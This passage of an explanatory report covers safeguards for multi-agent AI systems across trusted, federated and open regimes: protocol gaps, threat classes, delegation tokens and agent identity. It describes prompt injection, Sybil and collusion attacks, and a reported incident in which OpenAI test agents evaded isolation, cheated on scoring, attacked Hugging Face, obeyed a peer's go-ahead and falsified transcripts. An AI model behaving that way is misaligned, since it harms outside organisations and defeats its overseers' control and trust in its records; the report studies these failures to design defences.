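# Opening multi-agent AI systems to outside operators: which safeguards become mandatory as access widens

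## What is the difference between a trusted-operator system and an open federation?

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that can affect what the others do or know. In the simplest arrangement, one organisation chooses all the agents, can read their records and can switch any of them off. When other organisations connect their own agents, nobody has that control over the whole system. If anyone may connect an agent, nobody knows who all the participants are either. Without a single organisation in control, protection has to come from contracts between the parties and from the rules and infrastructure through which the agents interact.

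The agents discussed here are programs built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text in reply to text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, uses the word "agent" only for a system that runs a loop. The model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. A chatbot that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent in this sense.

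Agents form one system when they are linked, whether by a message, a structured call from one program to another, or a file that both read and write. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents, since each works from its own context. Linked agents can go wrong together in ways that no test of a single agent would show. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of the Gradient report for businesses, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist. A second created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents treated the file as evidence that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted, and all of them turned to recovering it, although humans repeatedly told them that there had never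 been a list. The Department uses this as an example of a system governed by a single organisation. Control over every agent therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but it does mean that somebody can look inside any of the agents and stop it.

### Three regimes

An agent's operator is the person or organisation with that power over it. Its principal is whoever it acts for, which is often but not always the operator. A counterparty is any other agent it deals with, or the party behind that agent. In a trusted-operator deployment, one organisation runs every agent. In a closed federation, several organisations run agents under a shared agreement, and newcomers go through vetting. An open federation admits any agent that uses the protocol, and no authority vets all the participants.

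Suppose a company uses an agent to buy its servers. At first the buying agent works only with the company's own agents, one that forecasts how many machines the data centre will need and another that checks each purchase against the budget. The buying agent drafts orders and staff send them. If it misreads a forecast, an engineer can compare both agents' logs, correct the instructions and restart the agents.

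Next, twelve suppliers under contract connect their selling agents, and the buying agent collects quotes and places orders itself. The company can still expel or sue a supplier, but it cannot check which model a supplier's agent runs on or what instructions it carries. Finally, the company accepts quotes from any supplier's agent that speaks the protocol. Some of those sellers will be firms the company has never heard of, and some may not be firms at all.

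These regimes correspond closely to the three tiers proposed by Reid and colleagues, who sort systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Regime | Tier in Reid and colleagues | What any two agents share | Trust between principals | Server-buying example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-operator deployment | Singular governance | One organisation's authority | By provenance | The company's own agents |
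| Closed federation | Federated governance | A participation agreement and common infrastructure | Mediated by the framework | Twelve contracted suppliers' agents |
| Open federation | Open environments | No governing body, at most voluntary standards | Verified, or absent | Any supplier's agent |

Because the tier depends on the minimum governance shared between any pair of operators, a buying agent that deals with twelve contracted suppliers and one stranger belongs in the open tier, since it has no agreement with the stranger. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources argues for sorting systems by shared governance rather than by architecture, task or scale because shared governance determines which controls are available and who can apply them. The argument is sound, but it means that a tier does not measure danger. An agent that only reads a stranger's public price list is in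 the same tier as one that can pay the stranger, although the second clearly needs more protection.

These categories fit some cases less closely. An organisation that rents its model from an AI vendor can still count as a single governing organisation, since Reid and colleagues treat the customer and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent. Their open tier covers any dealings on the public internet, even between parties that share only a web connection. They describe two ways for an organisation to operate there. It can give its agent few tools and narrow goals and assume that nobody is trustworthy, or it can give the agent a broader scope and have it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards, which they call polycentric governance. An open federation is closer to the second approach, but according to the Department's summary, the infrastructure for it, such as identity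 registers and reputation systems, is not yet widely established.

If a marketplace admits anyone who clicks "accept" on its terms and no one checks who they are, it is safer to choose safeguards as if it were an open federation, because it has the same main weakness. It still looks federated in the Gradient scheme, because its terms bind every participant.

### What the agent protocols specify and leave open

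A protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of messages. Two are in wide use for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026). The server buyer would need MCP to reach the company's stock database and A2A to ask a supplier's agent for a quote.

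In MCP, an application that contains the model connects to servers, each of which offers functions the model can call, data it can read or templates for prompts. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the software kits a month, four times the level at the start of the year, though a download does not mean that someone has built a working agent.

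The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies message formats in detail but leaves most questions of trust to the developers who build with it. Under its *Overview* (2026), clients and servers report their own names, the protocol does not verify them, and developers should not base security decisions on them. The specification recommends, but does not require, a framework for authorisation over web connections, and the two sides may agree on a different method. It also calls for a user's explicit consent before any tool runs, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

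A2A is younger. Google released it in April 2025, and its first stable version dates from March 2026. Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support it. It standardises four objects. The agent card is a public file that describes an agent, its skills, its address and how to authenticate to it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed or rejected. Messages carry the exchange between the client and the agent, and an artifact is the task's output. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client can see its card and the task's progress but not its model, memory, tools or plans. This opacity lets competitors work together, but it also rules out the inspection that a trusted operator relies on.

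A client also cannot be sure of stopping another agent. Under the A2A specification, it can ask for a task to be cancelled, but the request may fail because the work is already finished or the other agent does not support cancellation at that point.

The largest gap concerns permission. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) examines the specification clause by clause. A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation but leaves the rules for that check to each agent's builder. An agent that lacks the authority for a step can pause its task and send a request back along the chain of delegation until it reaches a person. A2A does not define what that person's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The server buyer's approval of one order for forty machines could therefore be taken to cover every order that the supplier's agent brings up that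 week. Requests also have no field naming the skill that the caller wants to use. The receiving agent infers it from free text, so an automatic policy check has no name to match against a list.

Crossing company boundaries adds administrative work. Under the usual method, as AGNTCY describes it, someone has to register each agent in advance with each partner's login system and look after the resulting secret. With twelve suppliers, one buying agent needs twelve registrations and three need thirty-six. Advance registration is impossible with a supplier nobody has met yet. AGNTCY builds identity software for agents and has an interest in finding such gaps, but its account is consistent with an early A2A text, which required servers to authenticate every request while leaving the process of obtaining credentials outside the protocol.

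### Open code, open protocol and open admission

People use "open" for three properties of these systems. Open-source code is software that anyone may read, copy and change. An open protocol is a published set of rules that anyone may implement. Open admission means that anyone's agent may take part, and it is the only one of the three that determines who can get in.

A system can have any one of these without the other two. The company in the example could build its forecasting agent from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, connect it to the budget agent through a private interface, and give outsiders no access to either. An open protocol does not require its users to publish code or accept everyone who wants to connect. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), a statement from the body that hosts A2A, Huawei has adopted A2A as the standard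 between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps on its HarmonyOS platform. Anyone can read the A2A specification, but that does not determine which apps Huawei allows on its platform.

Open admission on its own is easy to overlook because it often involves no agent protocol. A retailer's customer-service chat may run on closed-source code and use no published standard, yet anyone with a browser can type into it or have an agent do so.

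A firm can adopt A2A without joining an open federation, and it can join one while keeping its code private.

### When a safeguard is mandatory

Admission control means deciding who may join a system and what each participant may reach. The company's list of twelve approved suppliers is an example. A protocol safeguard is built into the rules of interaction, so it holds whoever the participant is. For example, a rule could require a third party to keep the buyer's money until the servers arrive. Moving to an open federation removes only one part of admission control, the vetted list (who should hold such a list is disputed). The company still decides what a stranger's agent can reach in its own systems.

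A safeguard is mandatory if, without it, an admitted participant who is careless, dishonest or hostile could cause serious harm that nobody could prevent, limit or reverse. This test assumes that everything else stays in place, and "nobody" includes courts, banks and insurers as well as engineers.

If the closed federation dropped the rule about holding the buyer's money, and one of the twelve suppliers accepted payment for forty servers but shipped none, the company could still recover the money, if slowly, because it has a contract and knows where the supplier's office is. The rule is therefore useful there but not mandatory. In the open federation, the seller may be an account that someone created that morning, and if the bank cannot recall the payment, no one can reverse the loss. The rule is then mandatory unless another safeguard limits the loss, such as a low cap on payments to new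 sellers. When either of two safeguards would be enough, the federation must have at least one of them, but neither is mandatory by itself.

The test leaves room for judgement about what counts as serious, though a lost payment for a network cable does not. Reid and colleagues are more permissive. They set out a range of controls for each kind of failure and let the deploying organisation choose, which requires it to weigh likelihood, severity and cost. That is reasonable for most controls, but it works less well when the harm falls on other participants, who had no part in the decision.

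"Mandatory" here means technically necessary, which is different from legally required. Statutes may require safeguards that are not technically necessary, and they omit many that are.

### Deployment in 2026

Few organisations had moved far towards open federation by mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two dominant patterns. The first was internal agents for productivity, such as coding and research assistants, whose output a person or a test can check. The second was external agents with a tight scope, which extract data from submitted documents or answer customers' questions from a handbook. Most of the start-ups the researchers knew of also sold tightly scoped agents. Systems of deliberately connected agents were rare, apart from coding tools that start worker agents for parts of a job. When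 an external service chained several agents, each usually handed the whole case to the next, and often only one was active at a time.

This evidence is thin, since the report thanks ten people for their consultation on industry practice and presents the result as a snapshot of an early market. The Agentic AI Foundation describes more activity, with A2A in production in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms, and Tencent's WeChat among the first large apps to let phone makers' assistants start messages and calls through it. But the Foundation is promoting its own project, and it doesn't say how many of these uses cross a company boundary. Both accounts can be true if cross-company agents exist mainly on a few large platforms whose owners set the terms. Those platforms would be closed federations.

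Consumers have moved with less caution. Programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes carry out open-ended requests for private users, who need no approval from a risk department, and these agents have begun to appear as "users" of services that companies designed for people. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the federated or open tier by choosing to operate there. Their own warning about such agents is in tension with that claim, because a customer or supplier who starts using an agent changes the system without asking anyone. Suppose that the server buyer, still in its first stage, reads emails in which suppliers' sales staff answer questions. If one salesperson hands that correspondence to an agent, the company's system gains an outside member, and the emails may not show it.

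## What can an outside operator do that the original design ruled out?

An outside operator can run an agent that nobody else in the system can inspect, correct or stop. Engineers who design for a single organisation seldom have to think about this, because they can choose every agent's model, read its logs and prompts, patch it, revoke its access and shut it down. Each of these powers deals with particular failures, and each gets weaker when other organisations' agents join.

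### What a single operator's powers are good for

By choosing the models, the server-buying company can avoid weak ones and reduce the risk that all its agents make the same mistake. If the forecasting agent and the budget checker run on the same model, the checker may accept the errors it should catch. Mixing models only partly reduces this risk, though. Reid and colleagues cite tests of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

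An engineer can read the logs to find where an error began, but logs help less when the harm came from many steps that were each reasonable but harmful when combined.

Once the engineer knows the cause, she can fix both sides of the exchange, for instance by replacing free text with a form that has a field for the quantity. Poor coordination of this kind caused about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems in one study that Reid and colleagues cite. Agents withheld information, didn't ask for clarification or acted against their own stated reasoning.

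Revoking access restrains an agent that goes beyond its task only if the system checks permissions at each action. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its buying agent to spend $20,000, realises it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

Shutdown stops an agent that nothing else has restrained. It must also stop any other agents that agent has started, because they can otherwise keep running with nobody in charge of them.

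### What each widening takes away

When suppliers connect their selling agents, the company keeps all these powers over its own agents but has only substitutes for them with the suppliers' agents. It also has only substitutes for testing all the agents together before launch, which a single operator can do because it has them all. Most of these substitutes disappear when the federation opens to strangers.

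| Power over a supplier's agent | Closed federation | Open federation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the model | The agreement can require suppliers to disclose or restrict their models | The company cannot rely on claims about the model |
| Read logs and prompts | The company sees its own side, and the agreement can oblige suppliers to share records | The company sees only its own side |
| Patch it | The company reports the fault and the supplier has a duty to respond | The company can report the fault, if it can find anyone to tell |
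| Revoke its access | The company closes its own systems to the agent, and the federation can expel the supplier | The company closes its own systems, but the seller may return under another name |
| Shut it down | The company can demand this under the contract | The company can only stop dealing with it |
| Test all agents together | Members can run joint tests | The company tests against imitations of likely sellers |

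*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists six things that participants in an open network cannot assume they share: an identity provider, authorisation rules, a means of audit, a reputation system, incentive rules and a way to settle payments. Twelve suppliers and one buyer could agree on all six in a contract. For strangers, the paper proposes using blockchains, ledgers that many parties keep jointly, to record such things as identities, permissions and payments. It concedes that a ledger cannot establish whether an agent's reasoning is correct or whether its actions through tools are safe.

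Mistakes are also harder to undo once they cross a company boundary. Inside the company, an engineer can delete a wrong entry from a draft order. Once the order reaches a supplier, the supplier may ship goods or hire subcontractors in response. To reverse it, the company then needs the supplier's consent or a formal dispute process. Both move at human speed, and the agents can make more commitments in the meantime.

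### Six classes of participant

How an outsider uses this freedom depends on its goal and on what it can see and send. In the server example, any selling agent sees the company's requests for quotes, including quantities, specifications and dates, and the replies to its own messages. It can send quotes, questions, files and progress reports. It should not see the company's budget, the company's forecasts or rival quotes.

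A faulty participant sends some wrong or misleading information without intending harm. Its owner wants to sell servers, and it otherwise sees and sends what any honest seller's agent would. It might quote "delivery on 3 May", meaning the day the servers leave the warehouse, while the buying agent takes this as the day they arrive. Both agents have filled in the form correctly, but the servers won't be at the data centre on 3 May.

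A compromised participant has an honest owner, but an attacker controls its agent. The attacker may have used prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text that the agent reads as information. If the participant is a supplier, the attacker can see whatever its agent can see, including past orders and contract prices, and can send messages with the supplier's genuine credentials. He could send the company new bank details just before a large payment. Vetting would not prevent this, because the supplier passed it honestly.

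A self-interested participant works for its owner's profit and may follow every rule. It can watch how the buying agent responds over many orders. If it finds after ten orders that the buying agent always accepts the third offer, it will make the first two absurdly high. It can also bluff, for example by claiming that another customer wants the last forty servers. Its owner doesn't have to ask for any of this. Reid and colleagues point out that a bargaining strategy can emerge while an agent is running, and cite simulated trading in which agents bargained in bad faith.

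A malicious participant joins to steal, spy or disrupt. At first it sees only what any newcomer sees, so it may begin by earning trust. For example, a seller might deliver ten small orders of cables and drives on time, then take payment for forty servers and disappear. Computer scientists use the term Byzantine agent for a participant that may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different peers. A seller that promised the same forty servers to three buyers on three different dates would be a Byzantine agent.

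In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants to defeat rules that count them. It can also combine the information all its identities receive. Suppose the company requires three independent quotes for every purchase. The attacker sends all three quotes from separate accounts and prices each well above the market, so the buying agent overpays even when it picks the cheapest. Accounts are easy to create where nobody checks who opens them.

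A colluding group consists of parties that really are separate but pursue a joint profit. Four of the twelve suppliers might take turns quoting the lowest price while the other three in the group bid high. Each sees only its own dealings with the company, but they can pool what they know. Each can truthfully prove who it is, so the identity checks that stop a Sybil attack don't prevent collusion. They may not need to exchange messages, because where prices are public, each selling agent can learn that its rivals match every price cut, and stop cutting.

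Whether designers can leave a class out of their plans depends on the regime.

| Can designers assume this class away? | Trusted operator | Closed federation | Open federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | No | No | No |
| Compromised | No | No | No |
| Self-interested | Yes, as far as rival owners go | No | No |
| Malicious | Yes, apart from dishonest staff | Only partly, through vetting and the threat of legal action | No |
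| One party with many identities | Yes, since the operator issues every identity | Yes, if vetting establishes who owns each member | No |
| Colluding group | Yes, as far as rival owners go | No | No |

Vetting helps most against Sybil attacks and somewhat against malicious members. It does little about the other four classes, so even a closed federation needs safeguards beyond vetting.

The company often cannot tell from a message which class of participant sent it. A promise of servers that never arrive may come from a bug, an intruder or a thief. Reid and colleagues cite a test called WOLF, based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to find a hidden enemy among them. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of the games, whereas the two sides are roughly evenly matched when competent humans play. A party game is very different from procurement, but the result is a reason to prefer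 safeguards that work whatever the sender's motive. For example, requiring a third party to hold the payment makes the company's money safer in all three cases.

### Seven challenges between organisations

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, ask which defences fail when agents belong to different organisations. They describe four challenges in how agents behave and three in the data they exchange.

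Agents can form a team for one task without vetting each other. The team may include a model nobody has examined, and an attacker could offer one that looks useful but has a hidden trigger. Collusion is difficult to forbid because the agents are there to cooperate. One agent may hold confidential data while another controls payments, so neither owner sees everything the two do together, and privacy law may prevent the owners from pooling their logs.

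Conflicting incentives can undermine joint work even without an attack, as when a finance company's agent and a healthcare company's agent each withhold facts that would help the shared task. Ko and colleagues also discuss impersonation under this heading, which is possible because no common authority confirms each agent's identity. The remaining behavioural challenge is drift, in which agents keep training on one another's feedback and someone who corrupts one agent's rewards can shift the aims of all of them.

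The first data challenge is provenance, the record of where information came from. Once a model has processed a supplier's text with the rest of its context, nothing in the output marks which part came from the supplier. Each company also keeps its own logs, so neither can reconstruct the whole chain. Ko and colleagues treat the loss inside the model as irreversible, but the software around the model can preserve some of the record. Reid and colleagues describe systems in which an agent writes a script and an ordinary program runs it, recording the source of each piece of data. This tracking doesn't extend beyond the company's own software.

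A second kind of leak comes from combining answers that each look harmless alone. In the paper's example, an outside contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks the human-resources agent for the name of the department's best-paid employee. Together the answers reveal one person's pay, but a filter that examines one message at a time passes both.

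Encryption that keeps data confidential can also make tampering hard to detect. Suppose a patient sends encrypted scans to medical agents at several cloud vendors and receives an encrypted prescription that only she can read. She then changes the dose and takes the altered prescription to a pharmacy. The vendors never saw the text, so they cannot tell the pharmacist what it originally said. Cryptographic proofs could partly solve this problem, but Ko and colleagues report that they often increase computation and communication by orders of magnitude.

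This position paper mostly argues for its attack scenarios and reports no experiments of its own. Other researchers' experiments support some of the scenarios, showing, for example, that injected instructions can copy themselves from agent to agent. Other scenarios are far from current practice. Drift through shared training requires firms to let outsiders' feedback retrain their agents, and few firms currently connect agents at all. The salary example is also weaker than it looks, because both agents belong to the same company, which could check the two questions together. The problem becomes much harder if an outside firm runs the payroll agent.

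Ko and colleagues want large-scale deployment to wait for defences against all seven challenges. They propose measuring progress with figures such as the share of new agents that pass identity and behaviour checks, and the share of critical actions whose causes someone can reconstruct. Operators could halt the system when a figure falls below a threshold such as 0.9. But calculating these figures requires counting all the agents and actions, which nobody in an open federation can do. The proposed remedies for conflicting incentives and for drift also need an arbiter that every side trusts. Members of a closed federation can appoint one, so the proposals suit closed federations best.

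### When one operator's agents turn against its wishes

An incident in July 2026 is strong evidence that keeping outsiders away is not enough to make a company safe. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

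No human directed the attack. The agents were trying to pass a test that was impossible for many of them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. Both METR and OpenAI say that agents already had correct answers, obtained by cheating, and expected the scorer to check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

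The table of participants gives a trusted operator a "yes" for self-interest and collusion because it has no rival owners in its system. Here a single owner's agents pursued scores against that owner's interests and organised themselves to do it. Some also accepted orders from their peers. One agent reasoned that running code on Hugging Face's machines would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Others refused to take part, so having the same owner did not make the agents behave alike either.

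OpenAI held all five powers over these agents but did not use them in time. An internal team had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, yet the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and the company took another day to connect its agents with the attack. The logs were not entirely reliable either, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

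The incident does not show how often ordinary business agents would do this. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, the tasks called for hacking, and the main model was an unusually persistent one used only inside the company. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and the second is probably too favorable because the company improved its monitors knowing how the incident had unfolded.

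METR did not check those claims. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR states that the report mentions every important removal. The approximate counts deserve more confidence than any detailed account of motives.

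OpenAI's agents were unknown to Hugging Face and not covered by any agreement with it. A system with one operator can therefore leave an outside organisation dealing with unknown agents, as an open federation does, without that organisation's consent.

### What every regime needs

Agents can be faulty or compromised under any operator, so the company needs some protections before the first supplier connects. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. The system should check every consequential action against the limits in force at that moment, and a message from another agent should never count as permission. If the forecasting agent writes "approved, go ahead", the buying agent still needs approval from someone with authority to spend.

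The limits have to sit outside the model, in software that the agent cannot change. A buying agent may misread or ignore a prompt that tells it to spend no more than $10,000, so the payment system has to reject larger sums. The same applies to limits on which networks an agent can reach, how many further agents it can start and how long it can run.

The company also needs records that its agents cannot alter, and someone to act on them. People who face hundreds of approval requests soon approve them by reflex, so automatic monitoring can pick out the few events that need a person's attention. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests to see how many the reviewers catch. Whoever receives an alert must have the authority to immediately stop the agents and any other agents they have started. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity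 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Outside limits, protected records and a working stop meet the test for a mandatory safeguard even under one operator. Without limits, an agent can do serious damage before a person can respond, and a stop is of little use if nobody knows when to use it. Agents also need an acceptable way to fail. If no supplier can deliver forty servers within the budget, the buying agent should be able to report that and finish without an order. This makes harmful shortcuts less likely but doesn't limit the damage from one, so it can only supplement the mandatory safeguards.

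All of these safeguards have to cover trials as well as normal operation. OpenAI had stronger protections for its public products but had not extended them to all its internal tests. The server company would make the same mistake if it tested a new buying agent on a live connection to a supplier with the agent's spending limits switched off.

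## How can an agent prove whom it acts for and what it may do?

A supplier that receives an agent's order for $20,000 of server hardware needs to know which agent sent the order, which software that agent runs, who is responsible for it, and whether it has authority to spend the money. An agent can have good evidence on one of these points and none on the others. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has authority without learning which person granted it.

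| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent this is | A signature made with the agent's own key | Whether someone has stolen the key or hijacked the agent |
| Which software it runs | Attestation, a signed measurement of the running code | Whether the software behaves well |
| Who answers for it | A credential in which an issuer names the operator | Whether the issuer checked carefully, or the operator can pay for damage |
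| What it may do | A delegation token that lists actions, limits and an expiry time | Whether the principal would want this particular use of the authority |

This evidence helps the company find someone to hold responsible and limits what a hijacked agent can do, but none of it shows good intent. A seller who delivers ten small orders and then disappears with the payment for a large one could supply all the evidence in the table. An attacker who controls a supplier's agent could too, because the attacker would be using the supplier's real key.

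Most such proof relies on digital signatures. An agent holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

In attestation, a protected part of the computer computes a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it. SPIFFE, an industry standard for giving running programs an identity, identifies the machine or software container. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) note in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE does not establish which model is running or how the model behaves. They propose also registering a fingerprint of the model and comparing the agent's measured behaviour with its record to detect a swapped model. This might catch a clumsy swap, but a model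 that behaves normally until a large order arrives would produce the same measurements as one that always behaves normally.

### One order, checked step by step

Delegation means passing a limited part of one's authority to an agent, which may pass on a smaller part. Suppose the server-buying company wants to spend up to $20,000 on hardware. Its authorisation server signs a token for the buying agent. The token contains the agent's public key, the permitted actions (request quotes and place orders for server hardware), the $20,000 limit and an expiry time.

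The buying agent starts a sub-agent to buy disk drives and signs a second token for it. This token contains the sub-agent's public key and allows less than the first: only drives, from one named supplier, for up to $3,000, within the next hour. The sub-agent then writes an order for $2,800 of drives, signs it with its private key and sends it to the supplier with both tokens.

The supplier's software first checks the signatures. The key that signed the order must be the one in the second token, the key that signed the second token must be the one in the first, and the first token must carry the company's signature. The supplier already has the company's public key from their contract. The software then checks scope. The second token must allow the order, and it must not allow anything that the first does not. Finally, the software checks that neither token has expired and queries the company's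 server to see whether the company has revoked either of them. If any check fails, the supplier rejects the order.

Someone who copies the tokens in transit cannot use them without the sub-agent's private key. The supplier also doesn't need the name of the employee who approved the purchase, which helps protect the employee's privacy.

These checks limit each token but not total spending. The buying agent could give seven sub-agents tokens for $3,000 each, and every token would be narrower than its parent, but together they would allow $21,000. If the second token did not name a single supplier, the sub-agent could also show it to all twelve and order $3,000 of drives from each, for a total of $36,000. No supplier sees the others' orders, so the company has to keep a running total itself.

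Many systems lack even this chain. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a community group at the foundation, which maintains the OpenID login standards, describes a request that passes from a person through three agents to an outside service. The service may see only the last agent, not the person or the agents in between. It then cannot tell whether the last agent is using its own authority or has been tricked into using someone else's.

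### Why shared keys and borrowed logins fail

The easiest way to connect an agent is to give it an existing API key, a long string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who holds the string can use it. If the forecasting agent, the buying agent and the budget checker share one key, the supplier cannot tell which of them placed an order, and the company must replace the key for all three to cut off one. The supplier also cannot tell from the key who authorised a purchase, and an agent tricked by a prompt injection may send the key to the attacker.

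When an agent uses a person's login, every log records the agent's actions as that person's. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group report that private equity firms have let AI assistants read files and email under partners' logins while investigating possible acquisitions. They also report that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If one of these agents wrongly rejects a claim, an investigator cannot tell from the logs whether the adjuster or the software did it. Shared logins also make stolen accounts harder to detect, because detection software relies on each account having one user with fairly steady habits.

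The group's remedy is to give each agent its own credentials, linked to the person or organisation it acts for, and to record both identities in every log entry. The group also wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes. Its members have seen tokens in use with four-month lifetimes, which are hardly better than permanent keys.

These are members' observations without counts, so they show that the practices exist but not how common they are. The Foundation also has an interest in wider use of its standards. Neither limitation affects the basic argument about logs. A company that accepts the argument may still need some keys because, according to the group, direct access to most language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required them in March 2026. Some companies put a gateway in front of the model so that the agents never hold the key.

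### When the limit changes during a negotiation

A valid token can still be out of date. This happened in the purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, which an agent negotiated over a few days in an online marketplace. The buyer corrected a mistaken limit of $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent had checked its authority only at the start. The company's only practical recourse was the marketplace's dispute process.

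Short-lived credentials would have reduced the problem. If the agent's token lasts ten minutes, the old limit stays in force for at most ten minutes after the correction, and for five on average if the correction comes at a random moment. Over three days of negotiation, the agent has to renew its token 432 times. Each renewal is quick and happens in the background, so it does not delay the deal. A brief failure of the authorisation server also does little harm if it ends before the current token expires.

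A live check confirms the agent's authority when it commits to a deal. A change in that authority can then go unnoticed only in the instant between the check and the deal, but every deal has to wait for the authorisation server to answer. If that server works 99.9% of the time, no deal can close for about 43 minutes a month. The company could let deals through during an outage, but then an attacker who can knock the server offline can also get past the agent's spending limit. The OpenID Foundation's group wants systems to refuse requests when they cannot validate the chain of trust behind a credential, and the same reasoning applies to a spending limit.

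| Method | How long an old limit can survive | Delay to a deal | During a server outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the start | The whole negotiation | None | Deals continue |
| Ten-minute token | Up to ten minutes | Almost none | Deals continue until the token expires |
| Live check at commitment | An instant | One request and reply | Deals stop |

A sensible system uses short-lived tokens for quotes and small orders, and a live check for anything expensive or hard to reverse. For example, a limit that is ten minutes old is acceptable for a network cable order.

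Who makes the live check also matters. Reid and colleagues suggest that the buying agent confirm its authority before the final deal, but a hijacked agent could skip this step. The company's payment system can refuse to pay more than $10,000, but by then the seller may hold a binding order and have shipped the goods. The seller's software could make the check instead, although a seller has little reason to look for grounds to refuse a larger sale. A closed federation's agreement can solve this by making an order binding only once the buyer's server has confirmed it. When dealing with a stranger, the company can write the same condition into the token, but it may be harder to enforce.

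Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period, during which the buyer can withdraw, and a structured statement of terms that both agents issue before committing. Both measures help with a mistake that no credential can reveal. Until the buyer noticed the error, $20,000 was the genuine limit, and a purchase at that price would have passed every check.

### Identity without a shared login system

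Twelve suppliers can exchange public keys when they sign a contract. For strangers, several technologies try to replace that exchange.

A decentralised identifier (DID) is an address that leads to a small document containing its owner's public keys. In the form that Ramil and colleagues describe, the owner creates the DID from a public key, without asking a central registrar, and proves ownership by signing with the matching private key. They argue that this suits agents because software can be copied or retired faster than any registrar could track. But a new DID shows only that someone holds a key, and anyone, including a thief, can easily create thousands of them.

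A verifiable credential supplies information about a DID's holder that the DID itself lacks. An issuer signs a statement about the holder, who keeps it and presents it to a verifier, and the verifier checks the signature. For instance, a chamber of commerce could sign a credential that links a seller's DID to a registered company. The buying agent could check the signature without contacting the chamber, but it would still need a reason to trust the chamber and a way to learn whether the chamber had withdrawn the credential.

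Agents also publish descriptions of themselves, such as A2A's agent cards. If the publisher signs the description, readers can check who published it and that nobody has altered it. A signed description may still be false. For example, a seller can sign a card that advertises next-day delivery and never deliver anything.

With Web Bot Auth, an agent's software signs its requests to ordinary websites, and the website looks up the matching public key to check the signature. Reid and colleagues recommend such markers even where websites do not require them. A signature lets a retailer recognise a known company's shopping agent, but an agent can omit it to try to pass as a human customer.

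### InterSAGE, a complete design

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these parts in one design that would run alongside MCP and A2A. A Global Agent Registry signs an identity card for each agent. The card contains the agent's identifier, its public key and the largest set of permissions it may ever use. Before signing, the registry checks the developer's key, a fingerprint of the code and the human operator's login, and it records where the agent will run. A protected program called the kernel holds the private key, and the model can request signatures from the kernel but cannot read the key.

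An agent that advertises a tool or skill needs a separate credential from the provider of that tool or skill. Anyone who finds the agent checks that the provider signed the credential, that the credential belongs to this agent and is still valid, and that the tool or skill needs no permission beyond the agent's maximum.

When two agents meet, their kernels verify each other's cards and work out what the session may include:

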